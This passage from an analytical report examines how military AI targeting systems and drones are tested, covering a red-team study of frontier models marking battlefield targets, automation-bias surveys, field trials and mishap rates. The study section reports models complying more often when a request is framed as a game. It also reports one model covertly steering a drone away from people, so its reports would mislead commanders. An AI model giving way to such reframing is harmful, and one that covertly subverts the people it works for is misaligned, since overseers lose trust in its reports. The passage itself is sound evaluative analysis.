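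Poor calibration also weakens a common safeguard, the minimum confidence required before a weapon can attack. If developers set the minimum at 80 percent, a program that assigns 90 percent confidence to its mistakes will allow attacks based on all of them. Developers can correct the scores by comparing them with results on a separate set of labelled images. The correction may no longer hold after a distribution shift, and developers need new labelled images to check it.

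### Capability and reliability

General-purpose models can occasionally do some difficult tasks that they cannot yet do reliably. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this difference on software tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 this length was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 3 hours at an 80 percent success rate.

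The difference grows quickly as the required success rate rises. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If the success rate is 50 percent on tasks of exactly 16 hours and 80 percent on tasks of 3 hours, the curve gives 95 percent success on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99 percent on tasks of about 4 minutes. The last two figures are rough extrapolations, particularly because 16 hours is a minimum and METR considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks.

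These tasks do not involve weapons, so nobody can convert the hours into a rate of wrong attacks. A model writing software can often run its program, detect an error and try again, while a loitering munition gets one attempt. The figures still show why one impressive demonstration is weak evidence that a system will succeed 99 times in 100.

### Frontier models as target finders

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether leading general-purpose models would help a weapon find its targets. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, asked models to mark targets or report people in images. They did not ask the models to order a strike, which models typically refuse to do.

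For the drone tests, the researchers built a three-dimensional battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They took frames from almost 200 camera positions to imitate the views of attack, bomber and observation drones. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian summary of the study, an image-generating model then made the scenes look more realistic. The researchers tested 14 models. Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79 percent of its responses, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 6 percent. When the researchers said it was a game, GPT-6 Astra's share rose to 92 percent.

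These percentages measure compliance, so marking an ambulance counts the same as marking a tank. Some scenes show errors. In one, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around about 14 civilians, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. Vals AI did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, so the study gives no overall false-positive rate.

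The satellite test comes closer to an error rate because one answer was plainly wrong. The models examined real images of Minab, in Iran, where a wall separates a primary school from a military compound. An American strike hit the school in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that the researchers counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline. Each model had 32 tries, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Albeu gives these results:

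| Model | School marked, plain request | School marked, described as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |

With only 32 tries per model, small differences between models may be due to chance. The 69 percent for Opus 5.5 is 22 of 32 tries, which is consistent with a true rate between about 51 and 82 percent. A model that never marked the school in 32 tries could still have a true rate of about 9 percent. All the tries involved the same school, so they don't show how often a model would mark other schools.

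The zeros for OpenAI's models probably owe more to caution than to better recognition, since the same models often marked the school when the researchers described the task as a game. To separate the two, the rate can be split into factors:

*P*(marks the school) = *P*(marks anything) × *P*(marks the school | marks something)

NDTV reports that Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92 percent of its satellite responses. If that figure covers the same tries, the second factor is 0.69 / 0.92, or 75 percent. A military customer would want a model that complies, so the second factor matters more for judging a targeting system. A zero caused by refusals gives little information about that factor.

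Compliance also changed between versions. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6 percent of satellite responses, compared with 92 percent for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 percent. Vals AI links the Claude increase to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The revision may be the cause, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the models.

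In another experiment, the models surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible. After each positive report, they received a picture of the same place after a simulated strike, with people lying motionless. Albeu reports that GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in round 7 and Opus 5.5 in round 18, while five other models continued to the end. These stopping points depend on the set-up. In one run that Vals AI reproduces, GPT-6 Astra covered all 30 locations and received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. When the researchers restyled the images to resemble a video game, Opus 5.5's refusal rate fell from about 90 to about 20 percent.

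Gemini 4 Carbon responded differently when it could also steer the drone. After several rounds, it sent the drone only to places without people. This spared the simulated people, but a commander could find it harder to detect than a refusal, because the reports would look the same as if no one were on the battlefield.

The study's results only partly predict real use. Most of the drone images were artificial, and the researchers left out military doctrine, legal checks and human oversight and lacked access to the model versions the Pentagon uses. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the test assessed image recognition rather than competence in a real operation, but agreed that today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Large models are also too slow and need too much computing power for most drones. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians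 as targets* reports that Vals AI sees a more immediate risk in using the models to label combat video for training smaller systems. A mistaken label could affect every drone that carries the resulting network.

### How people use a machine's advice

People can catch some of these errors if they know when to doubt the software. They can also reject a program's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement, a mistake called algorithm aversion, which is the opposite of automation bias.

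In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) argued that the two errors depend on how much a person knows about AI. They expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, and those with a little background to overestimate both their own understanding and the software. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. They expected people with a substantial background to rely on a program about as much as its record justified.

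They tested this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China included only urban adults. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The analyst provides a comparison, because people sometimes change their minds after any advice. If participants follow the algorithm more readily than the analyst, the difference shows how they respond to machines in particular.

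The results largely followed the predicted curve. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared at lower levels of knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the adviser, human or machine, was described as highly competent or less so. An army could therefore change how much soldiers rely on a program by advertising its test results, even without changing the program.

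The study is a limited guide to combat because its participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at risk if they misidentified an aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the sample is suitable because they have no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The study also compared people with different backgrounds rather than following the same people as they learned. The curve suggests that a short course might move a wary recruit into the overconfident group, but this design can't establish that it would.

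In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in a May 2025 survey of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They considered that military pressure for speed might make cadets rely too much on machines, or that training might make them more careful. The cadets were less prone to error than the public, and their trust better matched the algorithm's merits.

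The difference between the cadets and the public is encouraging, though modest, evidence that military education helps. Cadets are not yet officers, and the 236 who took part had volunteered, for a small amount of course credit, from the 529 whom the course director contacted. They completed the survey in a median of 12 minutes, without the fatigue or fear of a real operation. The public sample also dates from nearly two years earlier, or more, and many people became familiar with AI in the meantime, which could explain some of the difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused it.

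### Why operators have their own learning curve

Operators learn how far to trust a system by comparing its output with what turns out to be true, but in service they may rarely find out. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 recommendations per shift and 5 percent of them are wrong. Each shift then contains two or three errors, but an analyst who learns the outcome of only one recommendation in 25 will discover an error only about once in ten shifts. A run of successes is also easy to overrate. After 20 correct recommendations, the operator can rule out only error rates above about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

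When errors become known, people may draw the wrong lesson. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that distrust grows after a system fails, even if it is normally very reliable. They also cite work showing that people often wrongly blame themselves and keep relying on a poor AI. A new system is likely to make more mistakes in its first months, so some crews may stop using it before engineers improve it, while others may get used to its mistakes.

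Better software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a program makes ten errors in 100 recommendations and its operator catches six, so four get through. If engineers then cut the program's errors to five, but the operator checks less and catches only one, four errors still get through.

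An update can also make an operator's experience misleading. Someone who has learned that a detector confuses wrecks with tanks may keep checking for wrecks after engineers have fixed that fault, and fail to check for the netted farm machinery that the new version mistakes for tanks. A new crew may not know about either fault unless someone tells them, however many hours the system has been in service.

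## Field trials and exercises

In a field trial, the heat, dust, radio links and crew all vary at once, whereas a laboratory researcher can change only the viewing angle and hold everything else constant. A trial can therefore expose faults that nobody thought to look for, but testers often can't tell afterwards what caused a failure. The cause may be a hardware fault such as an overheated battery, a software fault such as a wrong classification, or an integration fault, which appears only when parts that work separately, including the crew, have to work together.

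### A fir tree and a dogfight

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which Marines tried to evade a detector developed for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For six days, engineers adjusted the software while the Marines walked around in front of the detector. On the seventh, the engineers put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to start 300 metres away and touch it without setting it off. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked while wearing its branches.

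The fault was in the software, which had learned what walking people look like. Engineers could add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the published story doesn't describe a second attempt against a retrained version. Eight attempts can be enough to show that a detector is unreliable, though showing that it is reliable would take far more. If the attempts were independent, eight successes out of eight would put the chance of getting past the detector at 69 percent or higher, with 95 percent confidence.

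A DARPA program that flies dogfights easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. The agency then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that many of the new behaviours that had excited people in simulation were the reasons pilots switched the program off.

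The program may have flown the way it had been rewarded for flying in a simulator, where there was nobody on board to injure. This looks like an integration fault between the program and its crew. It also slowed the learning, because when a pilot ends a manoeuvre early, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. DARPA later announced that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and in September 2023 the program flew against a crewed F-16. The line count doesn't show how many of the changes dealt with the pilots' objections. Wallin concludes that developers should involve operators long before the operational test.

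### Drone boats dead in the water

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 uncrewed boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the American defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The passage of the Journal's report reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* suggests that all 30 stopped, while The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number at over a dozen.

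Even the lower number points to a common-mode failure. If each boat had a one in ten chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that 13 or more of the 30 would stop is less than one in 400,000. The engines were probably fine. In a follow-up report, four sailors blamed the software configuration and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted it immediately. The designers may even have intended the boats to idle as a safe response to a command the software couldn't accept. That response would suit a single boat in open water better than a group of boats among other ships.

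The Navy said its people had handled the exercise safely. Anduril answered its critics in an essay, "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built", arguing that setbacks are a normal part of developing weapons. Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter that covers such companies, agrees that failing a test doesn't disqualify a system. They are right about that, since engineers can't fix a fault they haven't seen. But the sailors also accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military, which is harder to excuse as part of the process. Users can't easily work out what went wrong if they don't trust what the developer tells them. It is unclear from public accounts whether the same boats later completed the same launch with a corrected configuration, which would be the best evidence that Anduril had learned from the failure.

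Jeans reports that the Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command and cost up to a few million dollars each. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told him the Navy will have to adapt its tactics as it learns what the boats can and can't do.

### Ten days in the Mojave

The US Army held its largest recent trial of new technology, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 American and allied troops tried more than 90 technologies and concepts against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy there full time. Before the trial, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense (2026) that the temperature had recently reached 106 degrees Fahrenheit (41 °C) and that the heat would affect anything electronic.

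Most of the reported hardware faults came from the heat. Bolt-M, an attack drone made by Anduril, overheated if it stayed in the air too long. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said he had to keep it moving while he searched for targets. Soldiers dipped T-shirts in ice water and laid them over hot equipment. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that lithium-ion batteries in drones and other robots also performed poorly. However, the Perimeter 8, a hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, worked day and night.

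Wind and terrain caused more trouble. Some drones lost their link behind ridges higher than those the soldiers knew from the plains of Colorado. This is better described as an integration fault, since a hill can block the link even when the radio and antenna both work. One scout team put its antenna on a tripod away from its observation post and reported no crashes after that. But when a drone flew out of range, someone had to carry the antenna up a hill, perhaps in view of the enemy.

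A Wall Street Journal report on the exercise, as Sky News Arabia summarises it, describes a drone from Theiss UAV Solutions whose operators waited for its battery to charge and then needed another ten minutes to get it flying. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of that size in under a minute. The comparison reflects both the equipment and the crew's skill. Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, said it had very little time to train the operators and questioned one soldier's account of a ten-minute set-up and a 30-second delay. The division had kept the manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This made the trial more realistic but made it harder for the companies to tell malfunctions from operator errors.

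The exercise revealed little about autonomy because soldiers made only limited use of the drones' autonomous functions and AI tools, and identified targets themselves on a video feed. Serious faults in the detector could have gone unnoticed because it hardly ran. Minval Politika, another outlet that summarises the Journal's report, writes that soldiers flew the drones for no more than half their maximum endurance, to save battery power and avoid losing them. Anduril said that the Bolt-M was connected to the Army's new command network, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said that their drones were.

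Some of the equipment did well. A lieutenant who had lost two of his armoured vehicles used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles in the simulation without exposing his team. Military officials told the Journal that data-sharing tools had cut the time needed to plan missions and brief troops by two-thirds. A Shadow drone stayed connected when the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies.

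The soldiers fixed what they could on the spot. After one exhausting climb with 11 batteries and a carrying case, the scouts took two batteries and left the case behind. Anduril handed out a "cheat sheet" for overheating and said it was speeding up changes to its procedures, software and cooling hardware. Kommersant's *Тяжело в учении, нелегко в бою* (2026) ("Hard in training, not easy in battle") reports that the Pentagon will tighten its requirements on heat, moisture and power consumption. Most of these changes are still promises, and only another exercise in hot weather can show whether they work.

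The lessons also have to be preserved after the soldiers who learned them leave. The 4th Squadron, 10th Cavalry Regiment, one of the units testing the drones, held its final formation before deactivation at about the time the exercise ended. Observers had recorded its soldiers' findings, including how many batteries to leave behind. Army evaluators compared soldiers' complaints with the systems' digital logs and said that companies were fixing software problems between exercises. However, the evaluators concentrated on the command network and had no results to share when DefenseScoop asked.

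### A drone that ranked its own targets

A January 2026 trial in Sweden tested a drone's autonomy directly. The drone, which ran software by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, searched an area, ranked the vehicles it found, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. A person pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over.

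The strike drew wide attention only in September. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, points out in his headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. It chose its target within mission parameters that people had also set. The term "NATO-backed" also overstates NATO's involvement. Scaleout received 100,000 euros and access to test sites from a NATO programme for startups, but no NATO country had ordered the weapon.

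Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such software works, using what may have been a separate flight at −18 °C. A small network finds vehicles in each camera image. The software then estimates how far away they are from their apparent size:

distance = *f* × *W* / *w*

Here *W* is the real width of the vehicle, *w* is its width in pixels and *f* is the focal length of the lens in pixels. The software averages the positions from many images, giving more weight to high-confidence detections. It scores each vehicle on factors such as its type, the number of sightings and the detector's confidence, and selects the highest-scoring one. If it loses sight of that vehicle, it flies to the last known position and searches again.

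Single images gave errors of 0.5 to 5 percent, which would be 2.5 to 25 metres at a range of 500 metres. Averaging across images brought the estimates within one or two metres of the true position, but it only removes errors that vary from image to image. If the software misclassified a six-metre truck 100 metres away as a nine-metre missile launcher, it would put the truck at 150 metres in every image, and the navigation estimate would be wrong too.

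Scaleout reports no hardware failure, but says that heavy fog made detection difficult. To address this, it retrains the model at ground stations on data from each unit, shares only the resulting changes to the model, and sends the combined version back to the drones. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, engineers disconnected one computer, which continued detecting objects and sent its records once the link returned. This is good evidence that the system tolerates a broken link, but it doesn't show that the fog problem is solved.

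Scaleout's account also omits the number of flights and the rate of missed or false detections. It lists three kinds of target vehicle (launcher, command and radar) but no decoys or civilian traffic. A successful strike under those conditions shows that the parts can work together, but it is little evidence of how often the drone would choose the wrong vehicle on a busy road. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city.

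### How long the learning can take

Two older American programmes show how slow the whole process can be. Neither relied on a neural network to choose targets.

The MQ-8C Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter for finding and tracking ships. Northrop Grumman received the contract in 2012 and based the aircraft on the Bell 407, a commercial helicopter already in wide use. Although the Navy was already flying a smaller Fire Scout, it took seven years to clear the MQ-8C for operations, in 2019. In 2024 it decided to give the aircraft up. By then the Navy was also retiring some of the small warships it had intended to carry the helicopter, so it had less need for the MQ-8C even though the system had matured.

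THAAD, which destroys ballistic missiles by hitting them, started much worse but turned out better. Flight tests began in 1995, and the first six attempts to intercept a target, from December 1995 to March 1999, all failed for different reasons. In the first, a software error made the interceptor waste its fuel. Later attempts failed because of hardware problems, including trouble separating from the booster, a faulty seeker and a short circuit. In 1998 a panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, called this hurried testing a "rush to failure".

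A missile test usually reveals only the fault that ends the flight. If the booster fails, nobody learns whether the seeker would have found the target, so six faults can easily take six flights to discover. Suppose a new missile has six faults, each with an even chance of ruining any flight. It will succeed on average once in 64 flights, and fixing one fault improves that only to once in 32. Engineers can therefore make several sensible repairs without visibly improving the results.

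THAAD hit its target twice in the summer of 1999. The contractor then redesigned much of the missile, and flight tests resumed in 2005. The Army activated the first battery in 2008, thirteen years after the first flight. By 2019, the redesigned missile had hit the target in all 16 completed intercept tests. The improvement is clear, although 16 successes without a failure are still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 17 percent.

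Cheap drones should improve faster, because their makers can afford to lose more of them in testing. Fortune (2025) reports that the V-BAT, a surveillance drone made by the American company Shield AI, passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024. The company says the drone then flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025. Eight months is very quick by THAAD's standards, but the engineers were working on one known problem, and the Ukrainians could tell them exactly what Russian jamming was like.

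### Friendly ranges and selective publication

Few trials reproduce an enemy that well. Fort Irwin comes closer than most, because its resident regiment's job is to fight visiting units. In Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026), Captain Jake Thomas says these wargames repeatedly show an "over-reliance on technology." Army brigades there struggle with electronic warfare and AI-generated disinformation. But the regiment can't shoot real missiles at visiting soldiers, and it has no obvious reason to spend months taking apart a captured drone to find a pattern of paint that fools it. Part of the July battle was also simulated, and a simulated enemy can attack only in ways its programmers have thought of. According to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, the exercise combined live troops with people in simulators and computer-generated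 forces.

Even large exercises may give each system few runs. Ten days and thousands of soldiers may yield only a handful of short flights with a particular drone, especially when many units share the same airspace. DroneXL (2026) describes an earlier exercise at Fort Irwin in which an officer wanted 42 drones in the air at once and got four. Evaluators who looked only at those four could learn how well the drones flew, but not why the other 38 stayed on the ground.

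Trial results are selected again before they reach the public. Suppose that 20 companies each make one demonstration flight with a drone that works half the time. About ten flights will succeed, and if only those companies release videos, the public will see about ten successes and no failures. Journalists may instead favor failures, because a drone boat that has to be towed is more newsworthy than one that reaches its destination. None of the accounts of the Mojave exercise gives the total number of flights, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the failures they describe.

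Competitions with published scores are an improvement. In the Pentagon's first "Gauntlet", a contest for attack drones in February 2026, the British company Skycutter scored 99.3 and the Californian company Neros 87.5, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The scores rank the drones but don't measure how often they would work in a war. A stated pass mark is easier to interpret. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes tests by Ukraine's defence ministry in September 2026. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

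Other trials measure speed, which is useful but easily mistaken for accuracy. During the African Lion exercise in Morocco, an American officer told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a targeting decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes. A person still approved the target. The trial showed that the software saves time, but not whether the decisions were correct.

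### Who has to test

Developers have an interest in good results, so American law gives part of the testing to others. In 1983 Congress created the independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Pentagon. By statute, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed an operational test, and an assessment based only on computer simulation doesn't count. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in the roles they would have in a war. The Army's and Navy's own test organisations run most of the trials, while the independent office approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

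Cheap drones can fall outside this requirement because many programmes cost too little to count as major. An exercise like the one in the Mojave is also not an operational test in the legal sense.

Directive 3000.09 adds rules for autonomous weapon systems, and the 2023 text also sets requirements for weapons whose operator chooses the target. Both must go through rigorous testing under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. After an update, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships. Drones with terminal guidance generally don't need that approval, so most of the drones in the Mojave would have been exempt.

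The rule that updates must be tested may be the hardest to keep. Scaleout's system is supposed to send new models to whole swarms without manual intervention, and Hellander would like several versions a day. An American unit using such a method would have to test each version almost as quickly as it arrived. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, told an audience at the Center for a New American Security that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI and other software that needs continuous updating, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. He said AI updates may come within hours or days, and suggested training specialists who could test software with their own units, because sending every version to a central facility would take too long in a war.

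In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the independent office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued in a memorandum that the office was slowing the delivery of weapons with redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The complaint about delay has some merit, because soldiers in a war can die waiting for equipment as well as from using bad equipment. Wallin, who wants better testing, also worries about the Pentagon getting bogged down in process, and would test an AI system for personnel records very differently from a weapon.

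In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of the Pentagon's testing office, say that Hegseth cut the office's resources by 80 percent and drained much of the Pentagon's expertise. They naturally think well of the office they ran, but they don't defend all its old methods. They want much more automated testing, and updates that soldiers try out in small, reversible steps. They object to the cuts because the Pentagon dismissed experienced testers before the tools that might replace them were ready. They also expect the cuts to cause delays of their own, because commanders hesitate to use a system when nobody can tell them where it fails.

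Their most persuasive point seems to be the one about integration. A company can test its own drone and an Army laboratory can test a radio, but neither is likely to discover that the two don't work together behind a ridge in a sandstorm. The boats stopped in the same month the memorandum was issued, so the cuts can't explain that failure. But with fewer independent testers, the Pentagon will probably have to rely more on reports like the one the four sailors wrote.

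## Failure and success rates of systems in use

A field trial ends after days or weeks, but armed forces can record a system's failures for as long as they use it. Their longest record for drones covers crashes and other costly accidents involving remotely piloted American aircraft. For newer drones in Ukraine, the public figures are mostly estimates of how often they hit their targets. For targeting software, there is little data beyond counts of strikes and the civilians they killed.

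### Crashes per 100,000 flight hours

The US Air Force reports accidents as a mishap rate, the number of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. A Class A mishap is one that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys the aircraft or costs at least $2 million.

Early drones crashed often. The Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a briefing for American legislators, put their accident rate at 100 times that of crewed aircraft. A 2003 Pentagon study of drone reliability attributed the problem to the emphasis on low cost. Norris, a journalist who described the study's results before publication, quotes Dyke Weatherington of the defence secretary's office: "In the drive to make it less expensive, we have cut corners." According to Pentagon figures from about that time, the first version of the Predator, an armed surveillance drone, had 43 mishaps per 100,000 flight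 hours and the second version had 31. In the same figures, the rate for the Army's Hunter drone fell from 255 before 1996 to 16 afterwards.

The Predator continued to improve. According to Time, the Air Force later claimed a rate of 7.6, and an officer named Montgomery gave Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters a figure of 6.6. These figures don't form a proper learning curve, because some count lost aircraft while others count all serious accidents, and the years they cover are often unclear.

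Montgomery also thought it unfair to judge the Predator by how often people heard of crashes. A typical F-16 fighter wing flew about 15,000 combat hours a year, he said, and his Predators flew about ten times as many. At 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, the Predators would have about ten accidents a year, while a fighter wing with the same rate would have about one.

Another objection, from Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, is that the Predator was a new aircraft being compared with a mature one. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.6 A-10s, a crewed attack aircraft. By then the Predator had flown about 141,000 hours in total and the A-10 more than four million.

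They therefore compared the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, with crewed aircraft after equal numbers of flight hours. The cumulative rates below are theirs, and each is the total number of accidents divided by total flight hours up to that point. The other columns are calculated from those rates and give the approximate rate since the previous row.

| Total flight hours | Reaper, cumulative | Reaper, since previous row | F-16, cumulative | F-16, since previous row |
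|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 150,000 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| 337,500 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| 759,375 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

The Reaper had a lower accident rate than the F-16 throughout, and its record was similar to those of the A-10 and the F-15 fighter. But those three aircraft passed a million hours in the mid-1980s, when the whole Air Force had more accidents. The F-22 fighter reached 100,000 hours within about a year of the Reaper, and its cumulative accident rate at that point was only 6.4.

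Under the power law for reliability growth, the cumulative rate falls in proportion to *t*⁻ᵅ, where *t* is total hours and *α* is the growth rate. The first and last rows give

*α* = ln(11.5 / 3.5) / ln(1,139,063 / 100,000) ≈ 0.49

This is well above the Department of Defense's median of 0.32 for systems measured by time or distance. However, the Reaper does not follow the power law closely. Its *α* is 0.65 from 100,000 to 337,500 hours, then falls to 0.33 when the hours increase by the same factor again.

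Most of the Reaper's improvement came early, and its accident rate hardly changed after the first 100,000 hours. The cumulative rate kept falling mainly because the early accidents were spread over more hours. A fleet with 11.5 accidents in its first 100,000 hours and a constant rate of 2.7 from then on would also reach a cumulative rate of 3.5 by the last row. Each later period contains only about one to ten Reaper accidents, too few to rule out a slow improvement. The F-16, by contrast, kept improving until it had flown more than 500,000 hours. Air Force Times (2018) also reports that the drones' mishap rates fell sharply as operators got more practice, then levelled out.

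The Reaper may have levelled out early because it benefited from experience with the Predator, which came from the same manufacturer. The A-7, a crewed attack aircraft, is a precedent. The US Navy had flown it for about three years before the Air Force did, and its Air Force record lacks the usual early fall in accidents. Jaussi and Hoffmann think the Navy's head start is at least part of the reason.

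A change in the counting rules may also have contributed. The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* says that the threshold for a Class A mishap rose from $1 million to $2 million around 2010, and the Reaper passed 100,000 hours in the 2010 fiscal year. A drone that needed $1.5 million of repairs counted as a Class A mishap only under the old rule, while a destroyed aircraft counted under both.

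The record also excludes losses to enemy action, such as Reapers shot down by missiles. A critic writing in Time considered even the list of accidents incomplete because it showed only three Reaper crashes since 2006, and noted that the Pentagon had planned to buy 396 Reapers but expected to have 256 in 2017, which could imply as many as 140 losses. The rates in the table correspond to about 40 Class A mishaps in 1.14 million hours, far fewer than 140. Planners may have been cautious or may have expected the enemy to shoot some down, so the difference doesn't prove that the Air Force hid crashes.

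There is less evidence on the Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone. Greg Grigson, an analyst quoted by the Safety Center, said its cumulative accident rate was below the F-16's and pointed to its redundant systems. But it had flown only about 207,000 hours by 2017, so one more accident would have raised that rate by about 0.5 per 100,000 hours.

### What the crews and engineers learned

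People on the ground flew these drones and chose their targets, so the falling rates mostly show how people learn to run a fleet. The Safety Center attributes the decline to better pilot training and changes to the airframe.

Reviewers disagree about how often people were at fault. Adams (2005) reports that the Pentagon's 2003 study found human error in 17 percent of drone mishaps, while an Air Force review of 221 accidents from 1994 to 2003 found human factors in 60 percent. In a review published by the FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, the share ranged from 21 to 68 percent depending on the aircraft. The results differ partly because reviewers define human factors differently. A reviewer who includes poor training and confusing screens will find human factors in accidents that another attributes to a broken part.

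The share of accidents caused by human error can also change over time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist assisting the Air Force Research Laboratory, told a conference that equipment problems were the main factor in Predator accidents from 1997 to 2006, but that human error caused 83 percent of the more recent ones. The share could have risen even if crews got no worse. Suppose equipment causes 20 accidents and crews cause five. If engineers then fix the equipment so that it causes only one, crews will be responsible for five of the six accidents, or 83 percent, while making no more mistakes than before.

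The rush to use the Predator in combat made some of the crews' mistakes more likely. The Air Force had acquired it as a technology demonstration but soon needed it in combat, and the haste affected the design of the control station, the manuals and the first training courses. According to the FAA review, people could have foreseen many drone accidents by examining the controls and procedures.

A Reaper drone crashed in Nevada in June 2016 shortly after a new crew took control. It was flying at 8,500 feet, and the crew unknowingly activated an autopilot setting with a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet, so the drone began to climb. The pilot thought something had gone wrong and took manual control with a command that also disabled the automatic stall protection, then went back to the handover checklist. The drone stalled and spiralled into the ground. The autopilot had followed its settings, so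 there was no broken part to repair, but clearer warnings or better training might have prevented the crash.

These records contain almost nothing about how accurately a machine identifies targets. If a Reaper's crew attacks the wrong house and the drone lands safely, the flight adds a few hours to the total flown and so slightly lowers the mishap rate.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

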